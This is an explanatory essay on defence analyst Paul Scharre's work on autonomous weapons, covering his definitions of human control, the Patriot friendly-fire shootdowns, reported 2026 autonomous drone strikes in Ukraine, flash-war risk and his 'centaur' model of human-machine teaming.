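# Paul Scharre on autonomous weapons and the US-China competition in AI

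## What does Scharre count as an autonomous weapon?

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who writes about artificial intelligence and war. He first served in the US Army, where he led a special operations reconnaissance team in the 3rd Ranger Battalion and did several tours in Iraq and Afghanistan. He then moved to the Office of the Secretary of Defense, where he worked on policy for drones and emerging weapons. According to the biography that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons with Paul Scharre* (2020), he led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 as its policy on autonomy in weapons. Since leaving government, Scharre has worked at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington.

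*Army of None* (2018), Scharre's first book, is about weapons that find and attack targets by themselves, and the military, legal and moral arguments over them. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) is about AI and national power, especially the competition between the United States and China. Scharre thinks data, computing hardware, talent and institutions will decide that competition.

The argument over autonomous weapons depends heavily on what the term covers. Such weapons barely exist under some definitions, but under others navies have had them for decades, and a ban would apply to guns already installed on ships.

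Scharre defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once someone has activated it, selects and engages (attacks) targets that no human has individually chosen. Selecting a target doesn't require a mental process. In the interview, Scharre gave the example of a thermostat that "decides" when to turn on the heating, and he put the verb in air quotes. An autonomous weapon's sensors detect something that fits a pattern stored by its designers, and the weapon attacks it without a person having chosen that particular target.

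### Task, human control and complexity

In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for CNAS, Scharre starts with autonomous systems in general, meaning anything that performs a task on its own once activated, including a toaster. He says these systems differ in three ways: the task people give the machine, the relation between the human and the machine while it works, and the machine's complexity.

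The task matters because it largely determines how much harm a mistake can do. A driverless car can kill someone, whereas a toaster might burn the bread. The setting matters too, since the same car is much less dangerous on a closed track than on a street full of pedestrians. A single weapon also performs several tasks, with different amounts of freedom in each. In a 2018 Carnegie Council talk about his book *Army of None*, Scharre described the US Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which can work out a route around an unexpected threat, but only on its way to a ship that a person has chosen. The missile therefore has a good deal of autonomy in navigation and none in the choice of target. People who disagree about whether it is "autonomous" can both be right if they don't specify the task.

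Scharre calls a machine "fully autonomous" when nobody is in a position to step in, however simple the machine is, although in everyday speech the phrase suggests a clever one. His example is a thermostat in an empty house, which runs fully autonomously because the owner only finds out on coming home whether it did what it should. A far more sophisticated system that identifies a tank, displays it on a screen and waits for a soldier to press a button is only semi-autonomous.

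People usually use the word "loop" to describe the part of the scheme that covers the human's relation to the machine. Scharre defines the human's position relative to the loop by what happens after something goes wrong.

- With a human in the loop (semi-autonomous operation), the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for approval. If it has misidentified something, the operator has a chance to see that before it goes any further.
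- With a human on the loop (supervised autonomous operation), the machine keeps going unless someone halts it. Some delay is likely, because the communications link may lag and because a person needs time to notice the fault and work out what to do about it.
- With a human out of the loop (fully autonomous operation), nobody can observe the fault and correct it in time. People learn about it afterwards.

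The positions differ in how much time passes between a failure and its correction. On these definitions, a supervisor who has an off switch but only half a second to use it is therefore out of the loop, regardless of what is in the manual.

### Where existing weapons fall

Homing weapons date from about the Second World War, when Germany built a torpedo that steered towards the sound of Allied ships' propellers. A modern example from the Carnegie Council talk is the high-speed anti-radiation missile. A pilot who knows that an enemy radar is transmitting fires the missile at it, and the missile senses the signal and steers towards it. Scharre classes weapons like this as semi-autonomous because a human chose the target and the missile has very little freedom in space or time. He compares it to a police dog sent after one fleeing suspect, rather than a stray that attacks anyone it meets.

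Many homing missiles are "fire and forget", meaning that nobody can call them back after launch. If the only test is whether a human can correct a failure, the human is out of the loop from the moment the missile leaves the aircraft. Scharre's classification of these missiles works only if the task in question is choosing the target, which the pilot did before launch. That is a reasonable reading of Scharre, but it means that his scheme rests on two tests, who chose the target and who can intervene, which can give different results for the same weapon.

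Ship defences are more autonomous. The Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots down incoming missiles. Its crew normally decides when to fire, but a large salvo could overwhelm them, so the gun also has an automatic mode in which it fires at anything with the right speed, altitude and radar signature. The Army's Patriot air-defence system and the Navy's Aegis combat system have similar modes, and at least 30 countries used systems of this type by 2018. In automatic mode no human chooses the individual missile, so the Phalanx meets the definition of an autonomous weapon. It is a supervised one as long as the crew is watching and can switch it off in time.

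Scharre counts the Israeli Harpy as fully autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a single-use weapon that circles over an area searching for a target and then dives into it. The Harpy targets radars, can search over hundreds of kilometres and can stay airborne for up to two and a half hours. Whoever launches it needs to know only that there are probably radars in the area, not where they are. Israel has transferred the Harpy to Turkey, China, India and South Korea, and China has reportedly built a copy.

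Weapons like the Harpy are surprisingly rare, given that the technology is old. In the 1980s the US Navy had a missile that flew a search pattern over the horizon to find Soviet ships, but it retired the missile in the 1990s. Scharre asked people in the Navy why such weapons aren't more common. Part of the answer was that a ship carries few missiles, they are expensive, and they do not come back, so a captain who has no idea where the enemy is has little reason to fire one. This is less of a problem with drones, since a drone that finds nothing can fly home.

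### What the Pentagon requires

The core requirement of Directive 3000.09 is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not permit or forbid weapons according to the human's place in the loop. The Pentagon revised it in 2023, refining the definitions and tightening the rules on testing and review, but kept the core requirement. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine*, published in Small Wars Journal in August 2026, still treats the 2023 text as current.

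The wording of the requirement does not oblige a human to approve every shot. A commander who switches a Phalanx to automatic has exercised judgment over the use of force, and may well have done so appropriately, without seeing any of the missiles it then shoots at. In current American practice, a person does make the final decision to engage, according to an article in Small Wars Journal, but a practice is easier to change than a policy. The same article criticizes the term "appropriate" as still ambiguous, especially where an enemy is jamming communications, and calls for the Pentagon to spell out when a human need not be in the loop.

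### Zaporizhzhia and Bakhmut

In 2016 Scharre wrote that autonomous weapons "generally do not exist". The word "generally" left room for the Harpy and for ship defences in automatic mode. Two reports from the war in Ukraine, made public in the summer of 2026, make the statement harder to defend.

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians, a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times published an investigation on 24 August. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts think these were probably the first deaths Russia caused without a human in the loop. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the operators directed the drone to a specific petrol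 station, and onboard software, reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks, chose the object to hit in the last stretch of the flight. The drone failed to steer around a building and exploded beside it before reaching the station.

Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reports that the Ukrainian specialists found cameras on the drones but no antennas for talking to an operator. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. It is therefore very likely that nobody was steering, and that humans were out of the loop in Scharre's sense. This does not show that the drone chose its target, since a cruise missile flying to stored coordinates would look much the same from the ground. The evidence for that is the small Nvidia computer on board, which held unencrypted terrain images and code. The specialists said the code showed which kinds of target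 the software had learned to recognise. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the hardware was its own, but the reading of the code comes only from the Ukrainian side, and the wreckage the reporters photographed was from two other drones.

If the account is right, whether the drone was an autonomous weapon depends on what its target was. If the target was the petrol station, humans chose it, and the drone resembles a homing missile that finds its own way over the last few hundred metres. If the target was a propane tank, no human chose which one, and the drone meets Scharre's definition. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, takes the latter view and writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". This seems the better reading, because the crew of a Harpy also selects only a category, but it is a close call, and the drone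 had little freedom. By every account the drone was heading for a tank and hit an obstacle, so the three people died because of a navigation failure. A drone with a hand-picked target and the same poor steering could have killed the same people.

The other case fits the definition more clearly, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces reportedly sent ten quadcopters to the front near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, and switched them to what their makers called "Terminator mode". The drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and attacked. According to Castellanos-Jankiewicz, at least two soldiers died. As described, nobody chose the individual targets or could have stopped the attack, so the drones would count as autonomous weapons under both of Scharre's tests.

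The story comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who told it to New Scientist at a Ukrainian embassy event. *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." As a drone developer, he has an obvious interest in making drones sound formidable. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, and its official position is that it does not field such weapons.

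There are other cases like these two, though. Ukrainian analysts who took apart another Russian model, the V2U, found no parts for operator control but enough computing power to run recognition software. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, adds that these drones appear to select targets independently and to coordinate in groups using visual markings. Meduza cites Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine is testing drones that select their own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. The software both armies use at scale is still semi-autonomous, because it locks on to a target after an operator has picked it. Scharre's 2016 sentence was fair when he wrote it. Ten years later, "generally" may still be accurate as a statement about numbers, but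 these weapons are no longer hypothetical.

### The dispute over definitions

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, published in October 2026, former Pentagon officials Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue that autonomy is a spectrum, although everyone wants it to be a yes-or-no property with an obvious technical marker. They think the question should be how autonomous a weapon is, meaning how much discretion it has in selecting and engaging targets. That depends on both the technology and how people choose to use it.

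They have good evidence that the current vocabulary causes harm. People who use the same term may be picturing a cruise missile that can fly without GPS or a robot that decides whom to kill. They say the Pentagon's public break with the AI company Anthropic in 2026 arose partly from the difference between "fully autonomous weapons", the phrase used by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the Pentagon's "autonomous weapon systems". Those phrases differ in Scharre's vocabulary, where a Phalanx in automatic mode with an attentive crew is an autonomous weapon but not a fully autonomous one. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, asks only for an update. Even the government experts who meet in Geneva under a UN weapons convention have so far agreed on a characterisation of these weapons but not on a definition.

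Horowitz and Scharre wrote a primer on autonomy in weapons together in 2015, and much of Horowitz's objection is already in Scharre's work. Scharre told the Future of Life Institute that autonomy is the freedom to perform some task, in some environment, for some period of time. Freedom of that kind comes in degrees, and Scharre compares the homing missile with the Harpy by how large an area each may search and for how long.

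What he adds is a line across the spectrum, at the point where a human stops choosing the individual target. The Zaporizhzhia drone shows the trouble with the line, which is that "individual target" has no fixed size. It could be a petrol station, a tank at the station or the valve on the tank. Asking "how autonomous?" avoids that problem but runs into another, as becomes plain when the weapons stand side by side (the two Ukrainian cases as reported):

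| Weapon | What people settled in advance | What they left to the machine | Could anyone stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-radiation missile | One radar | The path to it | No |
| Phalanx in automatic mode | The speed, altitude and radar signature of a threat | Which incoming objects to shoot | Yes, given time |
| Zaporizhzhia drone | One petrol station, and a type of object | Which object there to hit | No |
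| Harpy | A region, and radars as the type of target | Which radar, over hundreds of kilometres | No |
| Bakhmut drones | A stretch of the front | What to attack within it | No |

The Harpy attacks only radars but roams much further than the Bakhmut drones, which attacked people within a small area. It is not clear which has more discretion, and no single scale will settle the question. Anyone who writes a rule based on the spectrum will therefore need separate limits on the size of the search area, the length of the search and the kinds of target.

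The two sides agree that AI that only recommends targets to commanders is not an autonomous weapon. Armies now use such systems; the American command in the Middle East has used one called Maven. Horowitz and Kahn insist that this software is not a weapon at all, because people decide whether to accept its recommendations and then pass the targets on to whoever operates the weapons. Scharre's definition also excludes it, since a human has chosen each target, however hastily.

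Castellanos-Jankiewicz raises a different objection, which finer grading would not resolve. The law of war treats an attack as the product of a discrete human decision. In a swarm, he argues, the decision to strike emerges from many sensors and machines acting on one another, and once an enemy has jammed the link, nobody can check afterwards what the drones saw. Under Scharre's scheme, such a swarm still counts as autonomous because no human chose the individual target. The scheme cannot be used to determine who is responsible for the deaths. Scharre sets legal and moral responsibility aside at the start of the 2016 report and asks only whether human control is effective.

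## Why does he expect autonomous weapons to fail in ways other weapons do not?

Scharre worries about how much an autonomous weapon can destroy after it goes wrong and before somebody stops it, and about the chance that many copies will go wrong together. In the 2016 CNAS report, whose argument *Army of None* develops, he allows that autonomous weapons may make mistakes less often than soldiers do.

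### Damage potential

Operators control an autonomous system by predicting what it will do, so that they use it only where it will work as intended, and by correcting it when it doesn't. Scharre counts any loss of that control as a failure, whether it comes from a broken part, a software bug, hacking or operator error. Risk combines the probability of a failure in a given environment with the harm that would follow. For weapons, that harm is what the Pentagon calls an "unintended engagement", meaning force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Such an engagement could kill civilians, hit the operators' own or allied forces, or make a crisis worse.

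Scharre uses "damage potential" to mean the harm a failing system could do before a human can correct it. It depends first on the inherent hazard of the task. A 2,000-pound bomb is more hazardous than a taser, and a weapon that targets people endangers civilians more than one that targets radars. Damage potential also grows with how long it takes a human to step in, how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how large an area it can cover.

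Scharre gives no formula, but until the ammunition runs out, the number of wrong targets is roughly the rate of attack multiplied by the time it takes to stop the weapon. If a gun takes on a new target every ten seconds and its crew needs a minute to notice a fault and switch it off, it can hit about six wrong targets.

The potential damage also grows with the number of identical weapons in use, because a software flaw in one is probably in all of them. One soldier's mistake can kill many people, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake on the same day.

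### One targeting error in four weapons

Scharre shows how much this matters by comparing four weapons that attack radars. Two exist, the high-speed anti-radiation missile (HARM) and the Harpy. The other two are hypothetical drones that fire missiles and fly home. In his comparison, all four have the same sensor and targeting algorithm, which starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for enemy radars.

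| Weapon | Time in the air | Wrong targets one weapon could hit | When a person can still refuse a strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| HARM | About 4.5 minutes | One | Before launch |
| Harpy | Over 2.5 hours | One | Before launch |
| Drone that needs approval for each strike | Hours | One per mistaken approval | Before each strike |
| Fully autonomous drone | Perhaps 8 to 24 hours | As many as its missiles can reach | Before take-off |

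A HARM can hit the wrong object only within the small area its seeker scans during a short flight. A pilot who sees one go astray can decide not to fire another. A Harpy also destroys at most one object, but it has over thirty times as long to encounter something it could misidentify as a target, and its operators may have no way to recall other Harpies already in the air.

The drone that needs approval can search as widely as a Harpy, but a controller reviews each target before it fires. If the controller misses a mistake, the drone fires only one missile at the wrong target, and the controller can refuse the next request. The fully autonomous drone's sensor and algorithm are no worse than the HARM's, but it can keep attacking wrong targets until it runs out of missiles, possibly over thousands of miles, because nobody has to approve each strike.

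Commanders might also send out the drones earlier than they would a Harpy. A Harpy doesn't come back, so launching one is already a decision to use force. A drone that can return might patrol during a crisis, before any fighting. If it then attacked a real enemy radar, it would have started a war that nobody had ordered, even though it had hit the right kind of target.

Scharre assumes that both drones make the same error and compares only the consequences. A fully autonomous drone could do less harm on average if its algorithm erred far less often. The advantage of requiring a controller's permission also depends on the controller checking before giving it, which is a large assumption.

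### Normal accidents

Scharre thinks there is a limit to how rare engineers can make such errors, and he draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow to explain why. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody can list in advance. If the system is also tightly coupled, one failure sets off the next with little time to react. Perrow called the resulting failures normal accidents, which are rare but inevitable over enough years of use.

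The standard example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown it. Then a pressure valve stuck open, and its indicator failed too. All of this took 13 seconds, but the operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and twenty minutes to find the open one.

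Military software can produce similar surprises. Scharre cites estimates that rigorous testing can reduce errors to between 0.1 and 0.5 per thousand lines of code. The F-35 fighter has over 20 million lines, which at that rate would leave 2,000 to 10,000 errors. When eight F-22 fighters first crossed the international date line, all their onboard computers shut down, a failure that testing had not revealed. With neural networks, even the designers may not understand why an error happens. Researchers found that image classifiers would identify patterns resembling static as animals or objects with over 99.6% confidence.

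### The Patriot shootdowns

Scharre's main military example is the Patriot air-defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait, according to the accident summary quoted by The Register (2004). A Patriot's software classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which would have threatened the battery. The "identification friend or foe" system, which lets aircraft identify themselves to friendly radars, should have caught the error but failed. The Patriot was not in automatic mode, so the operator could have refused to fire, but accepted the classification and approved the shot, which killed both airmen. British investigators found that the crew had about a minute to decide, according to the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024). Army investigators later criticised the Patriot community for "trusting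 the system without question", a case of automation bias, or uncritical trust in an automated system's output.

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt.

John Hawley, the Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led its study of the shootdowns, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that commanders kept the automatic mode after the Tornado shootdown but put the launchers on standby, apparently to get a second look before any shot. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference caused the system to report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer in charge ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare, but in automatic mode a launcher that is ready and has a target fires. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

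Accounts of this shootdown differ. Scharre treats the interceptor's switch to the F/A-18 as likely but unproven. Larry Lewis of CNA, a research organisation that works for the US Navy, writes in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) that the software mistook the plane itself for a missile and the operator approved the shot despite information to the contrary. That would make the shootdown another case of automation bias, whereas in Hawley's account nobody decided to shoot at anything. Hawley's account is probably the better one, because he worked on the Army's follow-up and explains the mechanism in more detail.

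The Patriots' record looks terrible as a share of their engagements, since two of the 11 hit friendly aircraft, or 18%. Ding counts three in 12 by including the F-16 incident, in which the Patriot did not fire. But the record looks excellent given how many chances there were for error. The coalition had about 60 batteries in the field and its aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so a Pentagon advisory panel estimated that Patriots had millions of chances to mistake a friendly plane for a threat. The panel called the system a "substantial success", according to MIT Technology Review. It also thought that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have done more to choose the targets, SpaceNews reported.

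Scharre uses these numbers to warn that a weapon with a small chance of error can seem safe and still make many errors. If a weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces in each encounter, a million encounters will produce about a hundred such attacks.

### What the Patriots prove

These examples are awkward for Scharre, who wants to keep people involved, because a person approved the attack on the Tornado and a person's order set off the attack on the F/A-18. He writes that humans were "in the loop" both times, but by his own definitions that is true only of the Tornado, since the battery that hit the F/A-18 was in automatic mode.

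Scharre says people stopped the error from spreading. After each shootdown they realised that something was wrong, took back control and changed how they used the system. The Patriot could not have done this itself, because it could not tell that it had hit a friendly aircraft. Scharre asks what would have happened if the Patriots had been running with nobody able to watch or stop them. The interference behind the F/A-18 shootdown was unusual and probably would not have recurred, but the Tornado error easily could have, since Patriots had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

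This is a good answer, but the human corrections were less impressive than it suggests. The correction after the Tornado was to put the launchers on standby, which created the situation in which an order to get ready became an order to fire. After the F/A-18, the Air Force barred the Patriots from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took them out of the fight, and luckily no more ballistic missiles came. Against an enemy with more missiles, the same correction could have led to many deaths. Hawley is also blunter than Scharre about the value of having a person at the controls. He thinks a poorly trained crew turns an automated system into a "de facto fully automated" one, and in 2017 he wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software.

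Ding objects on different grounds, arguing that only the F/A-18 shootdown looks like a normal accident. The friend-or-foe system had performed badly in exercises for years. Testers had found that Patriots could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, as Scharre himself writes in *Army of None*, but nobody fixed the problem or included it in operator training. Ding blames the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" process that the contractor Raytheon followed, soldiers tried the system only when it was nearly finished, too late to change the basic design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group ARI, likewise treats brittleness and opacity in newer weapons as design problems that operators cannot be expected to solve.

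Ding seems right about the Tornado. Hawley also calls the shootdowns normal accidents, but he had warned the Army about the automatic mode in 1992, eleven years earlier, and a member of the investigating team told him that his old paper had "predicted everything". The Army knew about the fault and went to war with it anyway, so it is hard to call the accident unforeseeable. This weakens the claim that such failures are inevitable, but it matters less for the argument about damage potential, which requires only that failures happen.

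Some organisations are much better at preventing accidents. The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, when it introduced a strict safety programme. It had lost only one more by 2003, when an admiral gave Congress these figures, and that submarine had not been certified under the programme. Scharre accepts that this works for submarines, but thinks it is effectively impossible to hold every military with autonomous weapons to the same standard.

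### Flash war

A weapon has an enemy who may hack it, feed it false data (spoofing) or learn how it behaves and exploit that, whereas everyone who works at a nuclear plant wants it to run safely. Having an enemy makes shared flaws more dangerous. A flaw that no one exploits does harm only where the right conditions happen to arise, and the interference that fooled one Patriot battery might never reach the others. An enemy who discovers a flaw can try to create those conditions everywhere at once. Soldiers ordered by radio to attack their own side will probably suspect a trick, but a hacked weapon lacks the common sense to do so.

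Two automated systems can also disrupt each other without any hacking. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones share index fell nearly 10% in minutes. American regulators concluded that an automated program had sold in 20 minutes what would normally take hours to sell, and that high-speed trading algorithms reacted to the sales and drove prices down. According to a review by AI and Faith, *Army of None* also describes the collapse of the trading firm Knight Capital. Knight's software ran out of control for 45 minutes while its engineers tried to find the fault, and the firm lost a net $460 million, more than all its assets.

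Scharre fears a flash war, in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate faster than humans can intervene. Each side automates to avoid being slower than the other. Neither shares its algorithms with the other, so nobody can test how the two systems will interact. Stock exchanges now have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too fast, and these tripped over 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No outside authority can pause a war in this way. In Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Scharre concludes that a flash war would be "downright disastrous".

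The analogy has two problems. First, the causes of the 2010 crash are still disputed. In 2015 American prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, but several factors probably combined to cause the crash. More importantly, trades take microseconds, while missiles and aircraft have to travel to their targets. Scharre concedes this in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice. He thinks an exchange of missiles would take hours and a ground invasion at least days, and that large-scale war at machine speed may be 30 or 40 years away. Cyberattacks are the exception, because they can unfold in minutes or even seconds. Outside cyberspace, a flash war would more likely be a few very fast exchanges that leave leaders with a crisis they did not choose.

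### How far the evidence goes

Much of Scharre's evidence comes from reactors, spacecraft and stock markets. The Patriot is a weapon, but its two friendly-fire shootdowns killed three people, far fewer than the mass fratricide he warns about would kill. The Zaporizhzhia drone fits his account because nobody could correct its faulty steering, but it could explode only once, so it provides little evidence of how a drone with many missiles would fail.

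Scharre admits that nobody can reliably estimate the risk. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Those estimates differed by a factor of a thousand for a vehicle NASA was already flying, so estimates for weapons that have hardly seen combat, including pessimistic ones, deserve little trust.

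In his report, Lewis rates the real risk from "common concerns" about AI in war as low. Those concerns are that AI will destroy the world, that autonomous weapons are unlawful, that no one will be accountable for them and that they cannot tell soldiers from civilians. Damage potential is not among them, so Lewis is not directly rebutting Scharre. Later, he lists lost communications and the lack of a human who can override the system as real risks, which is close to Scharre's position.

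Lewis does disagree about how much depends on the person at the trigger. He points out that planners, commanders and testers also control the use of force. In Afghanistan, international forces reduced the civilian casualties they caused partly by making critical decisions earlier, so that soldiers had fewer to make in the heat of the moment. Commanders could do the same with autonomous weapons, for example by using them only where there are no civilians or friendly forces. This would make failure less likely and reduce the damage it could do. It would help less against a failure that nobody had imagined during planning.

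### Petrov and newer AI

Scharre's favourite example of a person handling a situation nobody had imagined is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on duty at a missile-warning centre on 26 September 1983. The computer reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Petrov knew the warning system was new and didn't fully trust it. He also thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and the radar operators he called saw nothing. Although he later put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50, he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as launches. In 2016 Scharre wrote that an automated system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do".

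That was a fair description of software that follows fixed rules, but it is less clearly true of language models, which can discuss what an attack of only five missiles would mean. The 80,000 Hours interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, asked whether AI might now have enough context to judge as well as Petrov did. "They might, maybe," Scharre answered, but he said the question was how reliably they could do it. There are no training data for a surprise nuclear attack, and AI often does badly in situations unlike those it was trained on. Engineers also can't test such a system against real cases, as they can a self-driving car. If the system estimates a 70% chance of an attack, its explanation may not reflect how it reached that figure.

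This claim is narrower than Scharre's 2016 argument that machines cannot understand context. He now argues that people cannot check whether machines will understand it when it counts. Better models weaken the old argument much more than the new one. Handling Petrov's case well is little evidence that a model would handle a new case well, because the story is famous and was probably in its training data. Better judgment also does not remove the problem of identical copies, since a thousand weapons running one model could all misjudge the same situation.

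Scharre accepts some uses of AI in nuclear command. He thinks it could help track mobile missile launchers, and that militaries could train a system to generate arguments that an alarm is false, so that officers under pressure would think to check for a training tape or a research rocket. In 1979, a training tape briefly led American officers to believe the Soviets were attacking, and in 1995 a Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia. He opposes systems that estimate the likelihood of an attack. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, called VRYAN, but it rewarded KGB agents for filing reports and so fed the system bogus data.

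If Scharre could have one binding rule, it would require humans to keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. At the time of the interview, this was already Pentagon policy, and Presidents Biden and Xi had agreed on it for the United States and China. Scharre wanted Russia to join them, along with Britain and France, which had made similar statements. He had no good answer for how to verify compliance, because satellites can count missile silos but cannot inspect the software that controls them.

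## What does he propose instead of a full ban?

Scharre wants militaries to keep people involved in attacks while using automation for what it does well. He also wants governments to agree on a few narrow rules rather than ban autonomous weapons altogether. A military can do the first on its own, but its rivals would have to agree to the rules.

### Centaur warfighting

Scharre calls his model for armies centaur warfighting. Machines supply speed and precision, and people supply judgment. To work out which tasks an army can safely hand over, Scharre distinguishes three roles that a person can play in an attack:

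- The essential operator does something the weapon needs in order to hit its target, such as steering it.
- The moral agent judges whether the attack is justified, for example whether destroying the target is worth the likely harm to civilians.
- The fail-safe can stop or change the attack if the weapon malfunctions or the situation turns out to be different from what people expected.

One person can do all three. On 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E jets went to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One jet launched a guided weapon at coordinates supplied by the air operations centre, and an officer on board steered it using the infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape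 later showed the outline of a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing anyone could positively identify as a radar.

The weapon worked properly. Either the coordinates were bad or the radar had moved, so the officer was correcting for other people's faulty information. The crew would not have had to steer a GPS-guided bomb, but they could still have saved the church if they could see the target and call off the strike. Scharre expects machines to replace the essential operator in many weapons, often with better results, but he thinks the other two roles are far harder to automate.

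The C-RAM, which defends American bases against rockets, artillery and mortars, comes close to Scharre's ideal. Its radars track incoming rounds, and its software marks out a no-fire zone around each friendly aircraft. In theory it could do the rest without a person too, but an operator checks that each target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft is in the way, then presses a button that lets the gun aim and fire. The software tracks aircraft more reliably than a person could, and the operator is there to handle situations its designers did not foresee. He compares the operator to a circuit breaker in a financial market, because the operator keeps one mistaken shot from leading straight to another.

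But the crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 also had to approve the shot. Scharre accepts that without proper training and a culture of active involvement, a human would be in the loop "in name only". C-RAM is also an easy case because its operator is a fail-safe but hardly a moral agent, since nobody has to weigh the value of a mortar round.

Attacks on people are a harder case. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Scharre imagined a drone watching someone in a dark alley. With enough images to learn from, software could probably tell a rifle from a rake better than a person can. But civilians in the area may carry rifles to protect themselves from bandits, and someone with a shovel may have just buried a bomb. Scharre would let software identify the object but would be very cautious about letting it decide whether the person is an enemy fighter.

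A January 2026 monograph from US Army War College Press places less weight on the fail-safe. It urges the Pentagon to define appropriate human judgment throughout the engagement process rather than fixate on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. This makes sense for weapons that nobody can recall. But a late intervention can still matter, as it did when the officer over Serbia spared the church in the last three seconds, after all the planning was over.

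### The chess comparison

Scharre took the idea of the centaur from chess. Garry Kasparov, the world champion, lost to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. A year later he founded "advanced chess", in which a person and a program play as a team. The program catches blunders and suggests moves, while the person sets the strategy, points the program towards promising lines and chooses between programs that disagree. In 2016 Scharre wrote that such teams were the best chess players in the world.

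He conceded much of this in a footnote. He wrote that in fast games, where a player has only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human adds nothing and may introduce errors. He expected the same to become true of slower games as computers improved, and eventually of games of any length. Chess programs have become much stronger since 2016, so by his own reasoning chess is now weaker evidence for human-machine teams.

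This weakens his case less than it might seem to. Chess has fixed rules and both players can see the whole board, so it mostly tests people as essential operators, a role in which Scharre already expects machines to outperform them. People serve as fail-safes in situations that nobody foresaw, which rarely arise in chess. They serve as moral agents because someone has to answer for the killing, even if the software improves. The fail-safe role is most at risk, because of automation bias.

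### Speed and jamming

In *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons*, an interview with Harvard International Review, Scharre gives two reasons he finds compelling for taking people out of the loop entirely. The first is speed, because if someone fires a rocket-propelled grenade at a vehicle, its crew has no time to approve a shot at the grenade. The second is pressure from rivals. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, has asked how America would respond if its competitors' machines made worse decisions but made them faster.

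Scharre accepts a human on the loop for defence against missiles and rockets. He points out that today's systems protect ships, bases and vehicles with people in them, and that they shoot at objects rather than people. The crew can also physically disable them, so a hacker who takes over the software can't lock the crew out. He thinks armies could keep a human in the loop in many other situations with little delay. Homing missiles already steer themselves, and a person would only have to approve the target.

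The second reason is the loss of communications, through jamming or because the weapon is underwater. Scharre's 2016 report sets out three ways to program an uncrewed vehicle for this:

- A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that people have already approved, and defends itself only by non-lethal means, such as jamming.
- A fail-dangerous vehicle follows the same rule for its own attacks, but may use limited lethal force to defend itself.
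- A fail-deadly vehicle may also attack new targets that no one has approved.

Scharre thought the second option might be justified but doubted that armies needed the third for attacks. Jamming rarely cuts off all communication, and a person in a nearby vehicle could approve targets over a short-range link that resists jamming. He was even more sceptical about autonomous weapons that hunt people, because he expected the useful targets in the most heavily jammed areas to be radars, missile launchers and airfields.

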